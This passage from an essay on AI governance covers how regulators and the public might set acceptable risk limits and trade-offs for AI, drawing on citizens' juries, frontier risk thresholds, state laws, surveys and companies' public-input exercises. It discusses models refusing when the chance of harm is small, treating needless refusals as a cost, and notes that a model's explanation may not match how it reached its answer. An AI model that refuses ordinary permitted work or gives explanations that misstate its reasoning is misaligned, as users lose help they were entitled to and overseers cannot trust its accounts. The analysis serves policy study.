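The way the scenarios were presented may do more to explain why jurors treated the medical ones differently. The witnesses on strokes and kidneys spoke for patients, and included someone waiting for a kidney. The witnesses on jobs and crime were recruiters and criminal justice experts, not rejected applicants or offenders. The ICO also concedes that the questions encouraged jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. Some industry participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being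 misdiagnosed themselves.

The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, used the juries' findings in guidance advising organisations to consider the context when they explain a decision. The guidance sets out this principle but gives no figure for how much accuracy an explanation is worth.

### Proposals for limits on catastrophic risk

A jury can weigh errors against explanations because both are familiar. Setting a limit on catastrophic risk is harder, since it concerns events that have not happened. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that releases a powerful model accepts some of this risk whether or not it states a figure.

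Limits on AI can be set in terms of compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm may be. Aviation and nuclear power already have risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators judge risks between them by the "gross disproportion" test that British railways use.

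Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one, and think that a model able to correct laboratory mistakes would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 2,000. The model would add about 10 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 200, which is five times the limit. The ability to correct laboratory mistakes therefore becomes a capability threshold, and the developer may release a model with that ability only if safeguards remove at least 80% of the added risk.

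Only the 1 in 1,000 in this example is a value judgement. The other figures are factual estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against risk thresholds, so they wanted thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. But a company that sets no limit in advance can decide that a risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate.

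Choosing the limit means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing the risk, and whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one. The last decision is a larger-scale version of the refusal example. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally make these decisions, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. They mention public consultation as one way to help.

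Copying a risk limit from another industry would not avoid judgements about how much risk to accept, because existing limits differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a probability of 1 in a million a year, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is 1 in 100 billion.

Some limits also reflect a judgement about how much extra weight to give disasters. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident that kills ten people a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people a probability of 1 in a billion. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but has to be 10,000 times less likely. Most of the Londoners who discussed Underground safety in 1994 rejected extra weight for disasters, but they were thinking of 25 to 30 deaths and might have felt differently about a catastrophe that threatened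 a whole society. A deliberation body could usefully consider whether such a catastrophe deserves extra weight without estimating any probabilities.

### Who has set limits since 2024

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. The wording let them define the thresholds by capability instead of risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on having a third party set such limits and stopping development or release at once if a model crossed them. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would be effective, depending on the kind of risk, but they did not have to say where the limits should be.

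The public has had little part in setting the companies' thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on how it had decided what risk to tolerate, finding no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what they would accept. It scored the framework 34% on turning that tolerance into working thresholds, so the company had done more to apply a limit than to justify it.

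Many developers also measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use the idea inconsistently. If the baseline includes models already available, total risk can keep rising even when every developer stays within a limit on marginal risk. For example, if ten developers release models one after another, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, each can call its contribution small, although the total has risen by one percentage point.

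State legislators wrote the harm thresholds in the best-known American AI laws. California's SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced, covers risks that an AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly, used thresholds of 100 people and the same $1 billion when the legislature passed it in June 2025. These figures define how large a harm must be before the law applies. They set no limit on its probability, and California's law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

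*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction had set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI by April 2026, and it calls for "structured public deliberation" to choose one. Its models are the processes that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate and the statistical tolerances for approving medicines. These are odd precedents for public deliberation, because the paper itself describes them as expert consensus. Its argument for involving the public is stronger for emergency response and urgent medical decisions, where people used to rely on instinct and experts have no agreed failure rate to write down.

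### The Australian survey and the safety of flying

Surveys have asked the public directly about tolerable risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), by University of Queensland psychologist Noetel, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but experts' assessments implied it was at least 4,000 times riskier than that. The university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) attributes the figures to a technical report from November 2025.

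Noetel's article compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. At about 330 people per aircraft, that would be roughly 602,000 deaths a year (5 × 330 × 365), about 4,000 times the 150 or so deaths a year on commercial flights.

AI is not killing 600,000 people a year, so this must be an average over possible futures, most of which contain no catastrophe. The article does not show the calculation, but it gives forecasts of 2% to 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. These match a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Its most skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one, including a 0.38% chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people and about 75 years left in the century, that comes to

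(0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million) ÷ 75 ≈ 592,000 deaths a year,

or about 3,900 times the deaths from flying. The tournament's AI experts, at 12% and 3%, produce a multiple of about 28,000, close to the 30,000 that Noetel attributes to AI experts. This is probably how the survey's authors reached their figures. If so, two thirds of the 4,000 depends on the 0.38% chance of extinction, which is the hardest part to estimate.

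The 94% is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but it does not tell a regulator what numerical limit to set. Flying carries a risk of death of about 1 in 30 million per flight. If people had a billion conversations a day with AI systems and each conversation carried that risk, about 12,000 people would die every year. If the limit were instead that AI as a whole may kill no more people than aviation does, it would be 150 deaths a year. Either limit could be described as "aviation's standard", and respondents did not choose between them.

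The question also gave respondents no reason to accept more risk. The answers were more informative when the survey included costs and benefits. Eighty per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

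That last answer is the closest to a limit, because a bargain that splits people evenly is near the median person's break-even point. But it is hard to reconcile with the 94%. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity amounts to 8 million expected deaths, more than commercial flights would cause in 50,000 years. Either many people will accept more risk if the benefits are large enough, or they react to the word "catastrophe" and hardly to the percentage, just as the amount people say they would pay for a small reduction in risk hardly depends on the size of the reduction. Asking one group about a 1% risk and another about 0.1% would help show which explanation is right.

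Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their crashes can be counted. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews studies in which people demanded that these cars be much safer than human drivers. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver does not impress them. Others feel more outrage when a machine causes the harm, or would rather have a human in control even if the result is the same. A regulator should treat these reasons differently, because evidence can correct overconfidence, while a jury could weigh the preference for human control against the lives that safer cars would save.

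### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have also sought public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model that Anthropic and its partners trained on principles that members of the public proposed and voted on. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was equally good at language and mathematics. It also tended to respond to contentious questions by reframing the matter positively instead of refusing. Public input therefore appears to have changed how the model balanced answering against refusing, although participants supplied only principles and no numerical weights.

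OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's document describing the behaviour it wants from its models, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

OpenAI has also collected numerical ratings. In an exercise described on its alignment blog, participants saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant that the model should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated those.

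These ratings are closer to weights than anything NICE's Citizens Council produced, but they don't show how much of one criterion people would trade for another. If half the participants rate a criterion +8 and the other half −8, the average is zero, the same as if nobody cared. The scale also limits how strong a preference people can express, since the largest possible ratio between two whole-number ratings is 10 to 1. If a developer used this scale to weigh harmful answers against needless refusals, the model would never refuse a request with less than about a 9% chance of harm, however dangerous the subject. Participants also did not have to give up one criterion to get more of another. In Canada, jurors' ratings of this kind barely changed during deliberation, while their choices between groups of patients did change.

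OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "help shape". The Model Spec combines background values with explicit rules and a chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Developers and users can change the model's default behaviour within limits OpenAI sets. The Model Spec contains no numerical weights.

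Ranking the priorities cannot settle the refusal example, because if avoiding harm always came before being helpful, the cut-off would be 0% and the model would refuse almost everything. Even a model that uses judgement instead of a formula has an implicit exchange rate between harmful answers and needless refusals. If it starts to refuse when about 2% of similar requests would lead to harm, it is behaving as if a harmful answer were 49 times as bad as a needless refusal. A developer could reasonably prefer judgement for a capable model, much as the Citizens Council did for NICE's committees when they considered severity. Researchers could still estimate the ratio from the model's behaviour, just as others worked out that distance had made up 81% of the old lung rules, and then ask the public whether 49 is too high.

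### Why health had an easier problem

Health economists can compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug because the benefits of both can be measured in QALYs. AI developers have no such unit, but they may have to compare a death with a biased hiring decision, a leaked secret or a student who did not get help. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and measured benefits by company revenue, but doubt that this would work for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Without a common unit, a developer needs a separate ratio for every pair of outcomes, and the ratios people give may contradict one another.

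The probabilities are also more disputed than they usually are for a drug with trial results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 risks to have more than a 5% chance of catastrophic results even if governments and companies took practical precautions, and put five of them above 10%. The study surveyed more than 270 experts, and the forecasts run only to 2030, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The tournament's forecasters put the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the 24 risks include inequality and environmental harm, but a regulator who wanted to apply a 1% limit would still have to decide which estimates to use.

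O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 and argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities of catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This suggests that a public exercise confined to catastrophe would miss most of what researchers worry about. The other 97% may still take the risk of catastrophe seriously, since someone can put it at 5% and worry more about something that is already happening. The public's concerns overlapped with the researchers', and both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the leading harms.

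AI also changes faster than the institutions that might set its trade-offs and risk limits. NICE calibrated its severity weights on eight years of past decisions, and its study of public preferences will take until the end of 2027. The British juries of 2019 assumed that the most accurate system would give no explanation. Today's language models will explain any answer on request, though the explanation may not match how the model reached it. A jury now would need to consider how much a plausible but possibly false explanation is worth, which the 36 jurors in 2019 did not vote on.
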